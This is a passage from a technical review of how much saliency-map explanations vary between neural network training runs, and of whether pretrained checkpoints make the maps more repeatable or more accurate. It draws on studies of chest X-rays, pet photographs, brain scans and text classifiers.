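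Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues found similar results in a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the batches, or only the dropout. For images, they used a ResNet-20 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. They compared the maps of two networks only where both predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced the least agreement about which features mattered most. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less. Watson and colleagues likewise found similar consistency whether they changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate.

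### Equal accuracy, different features

Watson and colleagues reported very low consistency scores for neural networks in 2021. On handwritten digits, single networks scored between 0 and 0.07 with SHAP, although most classified over 98% of the digits correctly. An ensemble of ten ResNets reached 0.22. They describe no pretraining for these networks.

For chest X-rays, however, they fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121 to detect fluid in the lungs. Its consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. These results don't show that pretraining caused the improvement over the digit networks, because the X-ray experiment also used different images, a much larger network and a harder task, on which accuracy was only 76%. It also didn't include a scratch-trained network for comparison.

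Watson and colleagues compared the activity of corresponding layers in digit networks trained with different seeds to find out why such accurate networks produced different maps. The final layers were very similar, which explains the similar predictions, but the convolutional layers were not, so the networks reached nearly the same answers through different filters. A saliency map that describes its network faithfully should therefore differ between runs. Standard tests of faithfulness cannot detect these differences because they examine one network at a time. Scores on the two tests that Watson and colleagues tried correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3).

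### Chest X-rays and the question of initialisation

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two InceptionV3 networks independently to detect pneumonia and found that their maps differed considerably with every saliency method (*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*). Grad-CAM produced the most similar maps when they compared an InceptionV3 with a DenseNet121. They do not state whether the networks started from random or pretrained weights.

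*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a longer study by the same group, measures how much maps vary between fine-tuned runs. The paper describes its repeatability test as a comparison of "randomly initialized instances", but according to the methods section and supplement, the group loaded ImageNet weights, replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the network. The results come from one pair of networks for each of two datasets, one for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and one for pneumonia.

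They measured similarity with SSIM. XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores regions of the image instead of single pixels, produced the most repeatable maps, and SmoothGrad produced the least repeatable. Their other experiments provide two baselines. One is the similarity between one network's maps for different images, and the other is the similarity between a trained network's maps and those it produces after all its weights are randomized.

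| Method and dataset | Two runs, same image | One run, different images | Trained and randomised weights, same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

For collapsed lungs, XRAI maps of the same patient from two training runs were hardly more alike than one run's maps of two different patients. A trained network's map was also more like a randomised network's map than a second trained network's. XRAI's score of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that the two runs had learned the same thing. Its pneumonia score of 0.84 is stronger evidence because it exceeds both baselines. With SmoothGrad, two runs' maps of the same image were less alike than one run's maps of different images, which suggests that each network adds its own pattern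 to every map.

As a high standard for comparison, Arun and colleagues trained two U-Nets from scratch on annotated examples to outline the collapsed lung. The two networks' outputs had an SSIM of 0.98. Some of this agreement probably comes from large black areas in both outputs. But the annotations also show where the collapsed lung is, while a classifier trained only on the labels "collapsed" and "not collapsed" can use many different features, and these vary between runs.

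Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, froze several pretrained backbones and trained ten small heads on each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Within an architecture, Grad-CAM and LIME maps were mostly stable across the ten versions, though some architectures had poor stability. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings equally well. Because the backbones stayed fixed, the stability within an architecture cannot be compared with the low SNRs of networks trained from scratch.

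### Averaging over independent runs

If the variation between runs is noise around a common average, training more networks and averaging their maps should reduce it. Write the map of run $r$ as $M_r = \mu + \varepsilon_r$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible runs and $\varepsilon_r$ is that run's deviation. When the deviations are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of $n$ deviations has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves

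$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_r \varepsilon_r\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n}\,\cdot\,\mathrm{SNR}_1$$

When saliency maps from $n$ networks are averaged, the part they have in common stays the same size while the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging over 30 networks therefore raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) about 5.5-fold, and averaging over 50 raises it about 7-fold. Doubling the SNR takes four times as many networks.

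Woerl and colleagues conclude that averaging 30 to 50 networks raises every SNR they measured well above 1. This is slightly optimistic for the worst case. They estimated $\mu$ from 30 runs, so the estimate still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance, which makes the average map look larger than it is. Correcting for this lowers the input-gradient SNR only from 0.59 to 0.55, but it lowers the worst SHAP value from 0.25 to 0.17. Averaging 30 such SHAP maps would then give an SNR of about 0.9, and averaging 50 would give about 1.2.

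For some methods, the averaged map also describes a real classifier. The derivative of a mean is the mean of the derivatives, so the average of signed input gradients equals the gradient of an ensemble whose score is the mean of its members' scores. Someone who deploys the whole ensemble gets more repeatable maps of the system in use, but must run every network for every image. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tested ensembles of up to 20 models and found that their maps became more alike as the number of members grew. The gain can be small, however. When Watson and colleagues combined three fine-tuned DenseNets, consistency rose only from 0.333 to 0.337, perhaps because their measure detects even small systematic differences.

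Averaging cannot remove anything that all runs have in common, since that is part of $\mu$. This includes the effects of the architecture and training settings, the blind spots of the saliency method, and, for runs that start from the same checkpoint, whatever that checkpoint contributes. It also includes shortcuts in the data. If every run relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray, the averaged map will mark that label more clearly than any single map.

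Averaging maps across runs can also hide real differences. If half the runs recognise dogs by the head and the other half by the body, the average map highlights the whole dog, although no single network uses all of it. For Woerl and colleagues this is an advantage, because they want to learn which features in the data predict an outcome, such as signs in a tissue sample that a treatment will work. They interpret the variation as a sign that single maps are incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. But an auditor checking one particular network needs to know whether it uses the head or the body, and the average map doesn't show that.

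### Why summaries over many images can still be stable

Other researchers report that saliency results hardly change between runs. Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a three-dimensional convolutional network 20 times to sort brain scans from 10,000 people into ten groups by gender and age (*Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*). They mention no pretraining. For each run, they averaged the maps over many people and added up the relevance within each region of a brain atlas. The relevance of most regions stayed within a narrow range across the 20 runs, with a few outliers.

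Abrol and colleagues drew a new random split for each run, so the runs differed in their data as well as their seed. This should reduce agreement only slightly, because any two training sets drawn from the 12,314 people shared about four fifths of their members. They also report a correlation of 0.92, but it is between two saliency methods and does not measure repeatability.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, condense saliency maps even further. They divide each image into blocks, rank the blocks by average saliency, and take each block's median rank over the test set. They then correlate these rankings between classifiers, such as one for hair colour and one for gender, to see whether both rely on the same parts of the face. The correlations were stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and across 100 seeds for a vision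 transformer, all of which started from ImageNet weights. A VGG16 gave steadier correlations with one saliency method, and a MobileNetV3 with another.

These findings are compatible with the low SNRs. A region's score in one map can vary between runs for two reasons: a run may favour that region in every image, with variance $C$, or only in this particular image, with variance $D$. Averaging over $m$ images leaves the first part untouched and shrinks the second, so the variance of the summary is

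$$C + \frac{D}{m}$$

With $C = 0.01$, $D = 1$ and 1,000 images, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.0 for a single image and 0.1 for the summary, but the individual maps remain just as noisy. Adding up the pixels within a block or brain region similarly evens out noise that varies from pixel to pixel. A stable summary therefore shows that the runs rely on the same regions overall, but not that the map of any one patient is stable.

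This is compatible with the results for Watson and colleagues' digit networks, where a linear classifier could reliably tell which run a single map came from. The classifier must have relied on differences that recur across images, so $C$ was not zero for individual pixels. But such differences can be very fine, and they largely cancel out when summed over many neighbouring pixels.

Summaries of this kind also require each position to show the same thing in every image. Abrol and colleagues fitted all brains to a standard shape, and Achara and colleagues used cropped faces, chest X-rays and aligned brain scans. In ordinary photographs a dog can be anywhere, so you can infer little about a block's contents from its position.

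## Does starting from the same pretrained weights make the maps of different runs more alike?

Starting from the same pretrained weights probably makes the maps of different runs more alike, but most of the evidence concerns the networks' weights and features, and few researchers have compared the maps themselves. Woerl and colleagues found that starting from identical random weights did little to improve repeatability, but pretrained weights also supply features that fine-tuning can adjust instead of building new ones. Two runs that adjust the same features should produce similar maps, unless the target data allows them to rely on different ones.

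### Staying in one basin

Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Researchers often picture it as a landscape in which every point is a complete set of weights and the height is the loss. To test whether two trained networks lie in the same basin of this landscape, they move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. With $\theta$ and $\theta'$ for the two sets of weights and $\ell$ for the loss, the barrier between the networks is

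$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

A barrier close to zero means that the networks share a basin.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether performance drops along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks, using chest X-rays, photographs and quick sketches. They generally found no drop between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, but a clear drop between two trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also ended closer together. On photographs, their weights were 193 units apart, against 815 for the scratch-trained pair. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

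Saliency maps depend more directly on features than on weights. Neyshabur and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the features of two networks. CKA measures how similar a layer's outputs are for every pair of images in each network, then compares those similarities between the networks. A value of 1 means they match fully. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays.

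| Part of the network | Two fine-tuned runs | Fine-tuned run and its checkpoint | Two scratch-trained runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Block 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| Block 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| Block 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.0004 |
| Block 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned runs resemble each other far more than the scratch-trained runs do, but the difference shrinks towards the output. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM normally use the last block, where the similarity is only 0.16. Input gradients pass through every layer, so they should benefit more from the similar early features. Early layers tend to learn edge filters in any network, so near-zero similarity between the first layers of two scratch-trained networks is surprising, and the exact values should be treated with some caution.

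CKA also misses some differences that matter for a map. For example, if one network's feature maps are shifted copies of another's, their CKA is 1 even though their class activation maps peak in different places.

In several experiments, performance also varied less when runs shared a checkpoint. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy across 50 fine-tunings on ImageNet. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024), which includes 90 fine-tunings from fixed weights, also reports less variation in accuracy with pretrained models. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that stand in for physics simulations. Over a few runs, the range of errors in predicted lift was 2.1 to 4.1 times wider when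 training started from random weights. These results don't show that the maps agree, since networks with nearly equal accuracy can still have very different maps.

### How small accidents change a training run

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated why a pretrained start behaves so differently from a random one. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued training with the same batches, the same augmentation and exactly repeatable arithmetic, so any difference at the end came from the change alone. The change was either in a random direction or in the direction of one extra training step on a different batch. They report its size as a percentage of the size of the network's random initial weights.

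Kwok and colleagues first trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.01% at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier. Even changing a single weight was enough, which is a smaller disturbance than the rounding differences on ordinary hardware. The same changes led to much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% still mattered.

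A barrier can appear between two networks that work the same way if they have the same filters in a different order, because a straight line between their weights then mixes filters that do not correspond. Kwok and colleagues reordered the filters of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. They could not rule out a better matching, but they think it more likely that the networks really do work differently.

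The fine-tuning experiments used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and then trained on CIFAR-10, or the other way round. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, changes of up to 1% led to barriers of only 0.00 to 0.01. Barriers were much larger when the same architecture was trained from random weights. A checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pretraining gave barriers closer to those of training from random weights, so the benefit comes from having trained past the sensitive phase. Starting from identical random weights helps so little because the runs still have to pass through that phase separately.

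Stability also depended on the pair of tasks. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, perhaps because CIFAR-100 is the better preparation. More pretraining did not always help. Among the vision transformers that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one with an additional round of ImageNet training had barriers about ten times larger than one of the same size without it. On two of the language tasks they tried, the final checkpoint of a BERT model was less stable than earlier ones. They suspect that such models have fitted the pretraining data too closely.

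The fine-tuned copies ended with different weights even when there was no barrier between them. When networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the copies' weights ended about 39 units apart after an initial change of 0.001%, and about 40 after a change of 1%. Tiny differences therefore still grow during fine-tuning, but the networks stay within one basin. Kwok and colleagues also found that copies without a barrier could differ in their features, but they did not compute saliency maps.

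Kwok and colleagues' experiment leaves out much of the randomness in ordinary fine-tuning. The copies shared the same image order and the same randomly initialized head, both of which normally differ between runs. The researchers therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the instability of normal training.

### What the target data leaves open

A randomly initialized classification layer can change a class activation map even when the backbone is frozen and the loss has no barriers. Suppose two feature maps have the same average on every training image, but one responds to a dog's head and the other to its body. The class score depends only on the averages, so the training data provide no basis for weighting one feature map over the other. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value.

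Suppose one run starts with a weight of 0.1 on the head and −0.1 on the body, and another starts with the reverse. In both runs the weights sum to zero. If training raises each sum to 1 by adding 0.5 to each weight, the first run ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and the second at 0.4 and 0.6. The two trained models give every training image the same score, as does any mixture of their weights, so the barrier between them is zero. But the first model's map is brighter on the head, and the second's is brighter on the body.

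Real feature maps rarely have exactly equal averages, but small datasets cause the same problem. If a head has 1,024 weights per class and is trained on 200 images, plain gradient descent leaves at least 824 independent combinations of those weights unchanged. Augmentation reduces this number because each altered image counts as a new one, and weight decay, which is commonly used to pull all weights towards zero, shrinks what remains of the initial values. Larger initial weights make the effect more visible. In full fine-tuning, the random head also affects the backbone, because the first updates to each feature map are proportional to the head's weights.

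In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) measured how much runs from the same checkpoint can differ. They trained vision transformers on 121,135 chest X-rays, starting from the weights of DINOv3, a model pretrained on natural images. For each image, they listed the ten most similar X-rays according to each of two trained networks and counted how many appeared on both lists.

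Networks trained on labels for 13 findings shared only 6.2% of these neighbours when they differed only in seed, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. With other training goals, such as recognising two altered copies of the same X-ray, runs from the same checkpoint shared 41% to 65%. The label-trained networks were the second most accurate of the five groups, so poor training does not explain their low figure. On microscope images of tissue, label-trained networks of the same size shared 27%.

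These networks had changed so much from their checkpoint that they shared only 3.3% of their neighbours with the original DINOv3 weights. They trained for about 85 passes through the data, with a step size ten times the one Cedro and Chlebus used for full fine-tuning. Shorter or gentler fine-tuning might leave more in common. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained only one network per goal from random weights, so they could not measure whether scratch-trained runs agree even less.

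Networks with low neighbour overlap can also produce similar maps. The neighbours depend on all the features in the network's output, but the map for one finding depends on a single weighted combination of them. Training on 13 labels constrains 13 such combinations and leaves the rest fairly unconstrained. Two networks could therefore give a patient different nearest neighbours and still mark the same area for fluid in the lungs.

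### Two hundred fine-tunings of a text model

The largest experiments on explanations after repeated fine-tuning come from text classification. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to separate news from opinion articles. The seed determined the initial weights of the classification head, the order of the articles and the dropout. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. For each network, they gave every word or punctuation mark a relevance score using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the layers.

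The comparison used the scores for two short news texts that all the networks classified the same way. Across all 200 runs, the correlation between explanations was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Including only runs with very similar or very high accuracy made little difference, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.18 for the first text and 0.34 to 0.47 for the second. In one example, the explanations for two runs emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third emphasised political actors such as "government" and "European Union". All three networks were right, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions from their explanations.

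Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used the same approach to find out when explanations are stable, again training 200 networks per dataset. They correlated each run's explanation with the average of the others, which gives higher values than comparing two runs directly. If the runs deviate independently from a common average, squaring the result gives the correlation between two runs.

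In the simplest task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the networks had to tell which. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and highlighted the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class and there was no longer a particular word to highlight. The networks still learned the task perfectly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7, or roughly 0.5 between two runs.

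The choice of task had the largest effect. Explanations for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or number theory differed in stability from explanations for classifying articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences differ more clearly in vocabulary, whereas recognising an opinion depends on how words relate to each other. They also note that the texts differed in length and language.

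The text results show that a shared checkpoint does not guarantee similar explanations. They don't show that fine-tuning makes explanations less repeatable, because neither experiment included networks trained from scratch. They may also make fine-tuning look worse than it is for images. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary training randomness led fine-tuned language models to different basins, which is less common in vision models. Still, the "John" experiment has a plausible counterpart in medical imaging. Maps may be less repeatable for healthy patients, because "no finding" has no specific location in the image as a collapsed lung does.

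### What researchers have measured on images

No large experiment has yet trained many image networks from one checkpoint and many from random weights, then compared how similar the maps are within each group. Existing measurements cover only parts of that design.

Re Depaolini and Hasson provide the most detailed figures for runs that share pretrained weights. They froze the backbones, which should favour repeatability. The Grad-CAM maps of ten runs had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the six backbones, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The overlap (IoU) of the brightest 5% of pixels varied more, from 0.41 for DenseNet161 to 0.81 for VGG16. Unrelated masks of that size would have an IoU of about 0.03.

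Frozen feature maps can therefore still lead to noticeably different bright areas. This variation could not be detected from the predictions, which correlated at 0.90 between DenseNet161 runs, almost the same as for ResNet152, whose maps were far more repeatable. The variation came partly from the head's random weights, but each run also used a different split of the images into training and test sets, and Re Depaolini and Hasson removed feature maps from each network when this improved its predictions on the images they were explaining.

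*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. When networks of the same architecture were trained on five different splits of the data, the median correlations between their maps were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. The comparison varies the data and the architecture, so it can't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

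*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* has the design closest to a test of this question. It includes networks with entirely random initial weights and networks with ImageNet weights and a random final layer, with three training seeds. However, it uses Pointing Game accuracy as the score, and three runs could all pass that test with quite different maps. Cedro and Chlebus also compared scratch-trained and pretrained networks, but on localisation and randomisation tests, not on agreement between runs.

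### When runs agree because they share a checkpoint

Even if fine-tuned runs do produce more similar maps, the agreement may come from a fault in the checkpoint. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiment, VGG networks trained to predict authenticity ratings had some of the most repeatable Grad-CAM maps. But once the researchers accounted for ratings of image quality, the networks' predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19). All the runs had learned to predict quality instead. It is unclear whether the pretrained weights or the VGG architecture caused this, but retraining the head ten times did not reveal the problem.

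A simple model shows why more runs don't help. Let the score of one pixel in run $r$ from checkpoint $j$ be

$$M_{jr} = s + c_j + e_{jr}$$

where $s$ is the signal that all checkpoints have in common, $c_j$ is the effect of the particular checkpoint, and $e_{jr}$ is the effect of the fine-tuning seed. Suppose the last two are independent, with variances $C$ and $E$. Averaging over $k$ checkpoints with $m$ runs each leaves a variance of

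$$\frac{C}{k} + \frac{E}{km}$$

The table shows what remains after averaging 30 runs if $C = 3$ and $E = 1$. These values are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the two variances for saliency maps.

| Checkpoints | Runs from each | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.13 |

With one checkpoint, averaging 30 runs reduces the variance only from 4 to 3.03. A researcher who sees only those runs would not notice the problem. The variance between them is 1, so the variance of their average appears to be 1/30, or about 0.03, which is about one-ninetieth of the true value.

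In the same model, agreement between runs can rise without the maps getting any closer to the signal. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 across the image's pixels, and the other two effects vary independently from pixel to pixel. Two runs from the same checkpoint share the signal and the checkpoint effect, so their maps have a correlation of (4 + 3) ÷ 8, or 0.88. Two runs from different checkpoints share only the signal, so the correlation is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Yet every map in both comparisons deviates from the signal by the same amount on average.

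Some evidence suggests that the starting checkpoint affects what fine-tuned networks learn. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares networks fine-tuned on bird photographs by the visual concepts they learned. Average similarity was about 0.89 between two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with different seeds, and about 0.80 between networks from two checkpoints pretrained with different methods. The difference is modest and rests on very few networks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining method from that of chance.

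The pretraining seed alone can affect a fine-tuned model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that pretraining runs differing only in their seed developed markedly different internal representations early on and kept them. How well the models generalised after fine-tuning depended on that seed. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) used the same pretrained weights for all 50 of its seeds, and raised the concern that accuracy would vary more with different checkpoints.

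Saliency maps that reflect a shared checkpoint can still be accurate. If the checkpoint leads every fine-tuned network to rely on fur texture, a map that highlights fur describes those networks correctly. But agreement between these runs doesn't show that the task requires fur texture, or that networks fine-tuned from other checkpoints would use it too.

That kind of conclusion requires several checkpoints, preferably with the same architecture and pretraining data but different pretraining seeds. According to the formula, it is always better to spread a fixed number of fine-tuning runs over more checkpoints. But at least two checkpoints need repeated runs to separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining several networks is expensive, and published checkpoints for one architecture often differ in their data or training method. Comparing published checkpoints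 would still show whether the maps depend on the choice of checkpoint, but not how much of the difference is due to chance.

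## Are the maps of fine-tuned models noisier or less accurate than those of models trained from scratch?

Fine-tuned models do not consistently have less accurate saliency maps than models trained from scratch. In the largest comparison, Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining improved the maps in some cases and worsened them in about as many others. Whether fine-tuned models have noisier maps is unknown, because nobody appears to have measured visual noise in both kinds of model. Most of the evidence concerns localisation accuracy, which is how well the brightest parts of a map match a region that matters for the task.

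### Eleven networks and five kinds of map

Cedro and Chlebus used three datasets: pet photographs, chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, and chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). On each dataset they trained seven networks from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained ones, with three seeds per network, for a total of 99 runs. Only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 appear in both groups, so the other comparisons mix the effect of pretraining with that of the architecture.

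For each run, they drew maps of 200 test images with five methods. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP (a faster approximation of SHAP) work on the gradients of individual pixels. The other two methods are Grad-CAM and Feature Permutation. Feature Permutation divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, swaps each patch with those of other images, and records how much the network's performance changes.

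The table shows ResNet-50's Relevance Rank Accuracy, the share of a map's top-ranked pixels that lie inside the marked region. The pretrained version started from ImageNet weights. A random map would score roughly the fraction of the image that the region covers.

| Method | Pets, scratch | Pets, pretrained | COVID-19, scratch | COVID-19, pretrained | Collapsed lung, scratch | Collapsed lung, pretrained |
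|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.373 | 0.458 | 0.229 | 0.266 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Input gradient | 0.331 | 0.367 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.339 | 0.358 | 0.214 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.328 | 0.372 | 0.279 | 0.292 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Random map | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

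On the pet photographs, pretraining raised the score of every method. Grad-CAM gained the most, and its lead over a random map roughly doubled, from 0.076 to 0.161. Even so, more than half of the pretrained network's top-ranked pixels fell outside the animal.

On the COVID-19 X-rays, Grad-CAM maps were better with pretraining, but maps from the three pixel-level methods were worse. This is the cleaner of the two comparisons because both versions of ResNet-50 had learned the task about equally well, with AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 and validation losses of 0.07 and 0.05. On the pets, the AUCs were just as close but the losses were 0.17 and 0.01, so some of the improvement there may come from one network being better at the task. Grad-CAM uses only the last feature maps, whereas input gradients pass through every layer, so the two need not change in the same direction. An auditor's conclusion about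 whether pretraining helped on the X-rays would therefore depend on which method they used.

Three runs per group are too few to establish these differences firmly. A rough t-test on the published means and standard deviations, counting each seed's average as one observation, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both Grad-CAM improvements and about 0.05 for the decline in input gradients on the COVID-19 X-rays. These p-values are approximate because the published standard deviations have only two decimals.

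The second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, also accounts for negative values. Grad-CAM maps have none, so their score is half the share of the map's weight that lies inside the region. On this measure, 36% of the scratch-trained network's weight fell on the pet, and 45% of the pretrained network's. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the shares were 22% and 24%, respectively.

For the pixel-level methods, Dual-Polarity Precision was close to 0.5 for nearly every network. A random map scores 0.5, but so does any map whose positive and negative values have the same spatial distribution. For example, if 80% of the positive weight and 80% of the negative weight lie on the animal, the score is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5. Gradients often change sign from one pixel to the next, so these maps could score near 0.5 without being random. The measure is therefore of little use for judging whether pretraining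 helps these methods.

### Collapsed lungs and a checkpoint trained on X-rays

All the ResNet-50 maps for collapsed lungs scored close to a random map. The regions are very small, averaging 709 pixels in area. A ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels, more than the average region. Grad-CAM could hardly have scored well whatever the network had learned. The pixel-level methods don't have this limit, but they did no better.

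Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the marked regions, such as an artefact of how the images were made. Their scratch-trained ResNet-50 also had an AUC of only 0.77. It trained for an average of 1,034 seconds, less than the much smaller ResNet-18 did, which suggests the automatic stopping rule ended at least one run too early.

DenseNet-121 provides a fairer comparison on this dataset. The pretrained version started from the checkpoint trained on chest radiographs, the same kind of image, and both versions reached an AUC of 0.86. The scratch-trained network still had more accurate maps. Its input gradients scored 0.033, while the pretrained network's scored 0.014, no better than chance. Integrated Gradients scored 0.032 for the scratch-trained network and 0.019 for the pretrained one. The difference for Grad-CAM was small (0.024 and 0.020) and not statistically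 significant.

This result suggests that pretraining on similar images does not necessarily improve the maps. Both sets of maps were poor, however, with about 97% of the scratch-trained network's top-ranked pixels lying outside the marked region.

The X-ray checkpoint did not transfer well to the other two datasets. None of its runs met the convergence criterion within the 100-epoch limit, and on the pets its AUC was only 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the scratch-trained DenseNet-121. Its maps there were slightly worse for every method except Feature Permutation. On the COVID-19 X-rays, however, the same checkpoint produced the most accurate Grad-CAM maps of all 11 networks, scoring 0.349 compared with 0.221 for the scratch-trained version. A network can evidently produce accurate Grad-CAM maps before it has finished learning the task, though it is unclear why this one did.

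The spread between seeds shows no clear pattern either. On the pet images, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's average Grad-CAM score was 0.04 with pretraining and 0.01 without. For DenseNet-121 on the COVID-19 X-rays, it was 0.02 with pretraining and 0.05 without. These figures show only how repeatable the average score is, and a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise.

### An even split in the significance tests

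Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 significance tests comparing pretrained and scratch-trained networks, covering two architectures, three datasets, five saliency methods and two measures. After they corrected for multiple testing, 30 differences were significant. The pretrained network scored higher in 15 of these, and the scratch-trained network did as well or better in the other 15.

They advise against using the runs that failed to converge as primary evidence. Leaving those out removes 20 tests, and 16 of the remaining 40 are significant. The split is still even, with eight favouring pretraining and eight favouring training from scratch, but it follows the datasets closely. All eight results in favour of pretraining come from the ImageNet ResNet-50 on pets and COVID-19 X-rays, while six of the eight in favour of training from scratch come from the collapsed-lung X-rays. Pretraining may therefore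 have real effects in different directions on different datasets, which an overall count hides.

The count also gives very small differences the same weight as large ones. One of the results in favour of pretraining is a rise in Dual-Polarity Precision from 0.497 to 0.500. The larger differences include Grad-CAM on the pets, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means that a random map from the pretrained group scores higher than a random map from the scratch-trained group about 60% of the time. The tests also overstate how certain the differences are, because they treat images from the same network as independent.

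### Different training schedules

Besides starting from different weights, the pretrained networks went through a separate stage to train the new head, and then took much smaller steps than the scratch-trained ones. These choices are sensible for each kind of network, but any difference between their maps could come from the pretrained features, the smaller steps or the extra stage.

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 also took longer than training it from scratch on all three datasets, for example 1,227 seconds against 797 on the COVID-19 X-rays. A smaller step size keeps a network closer to its checkpoint, so the results may apply less well to fine-tuning with larger steps. A researcher could separate these causes by fine-tuning the same checkpoint with several step sizes and also varying the step size when training from scratch.

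Cedro and Chlebus also converted every image to greyscale. X-rays lose little from this, but a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned colour features that it cannot use on grey pet photographs. Pretraining might therefore have helped more if the pet photographs had stayed in colour.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Human annotations can miss relevant parts of an image that a network uses. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by adding artificial lesions to brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults, so the correct region was known exactly. Each image contained three to five lesions, which were bright spots of either all round or all irregular shape, and the network had to tell the two shapes apart.

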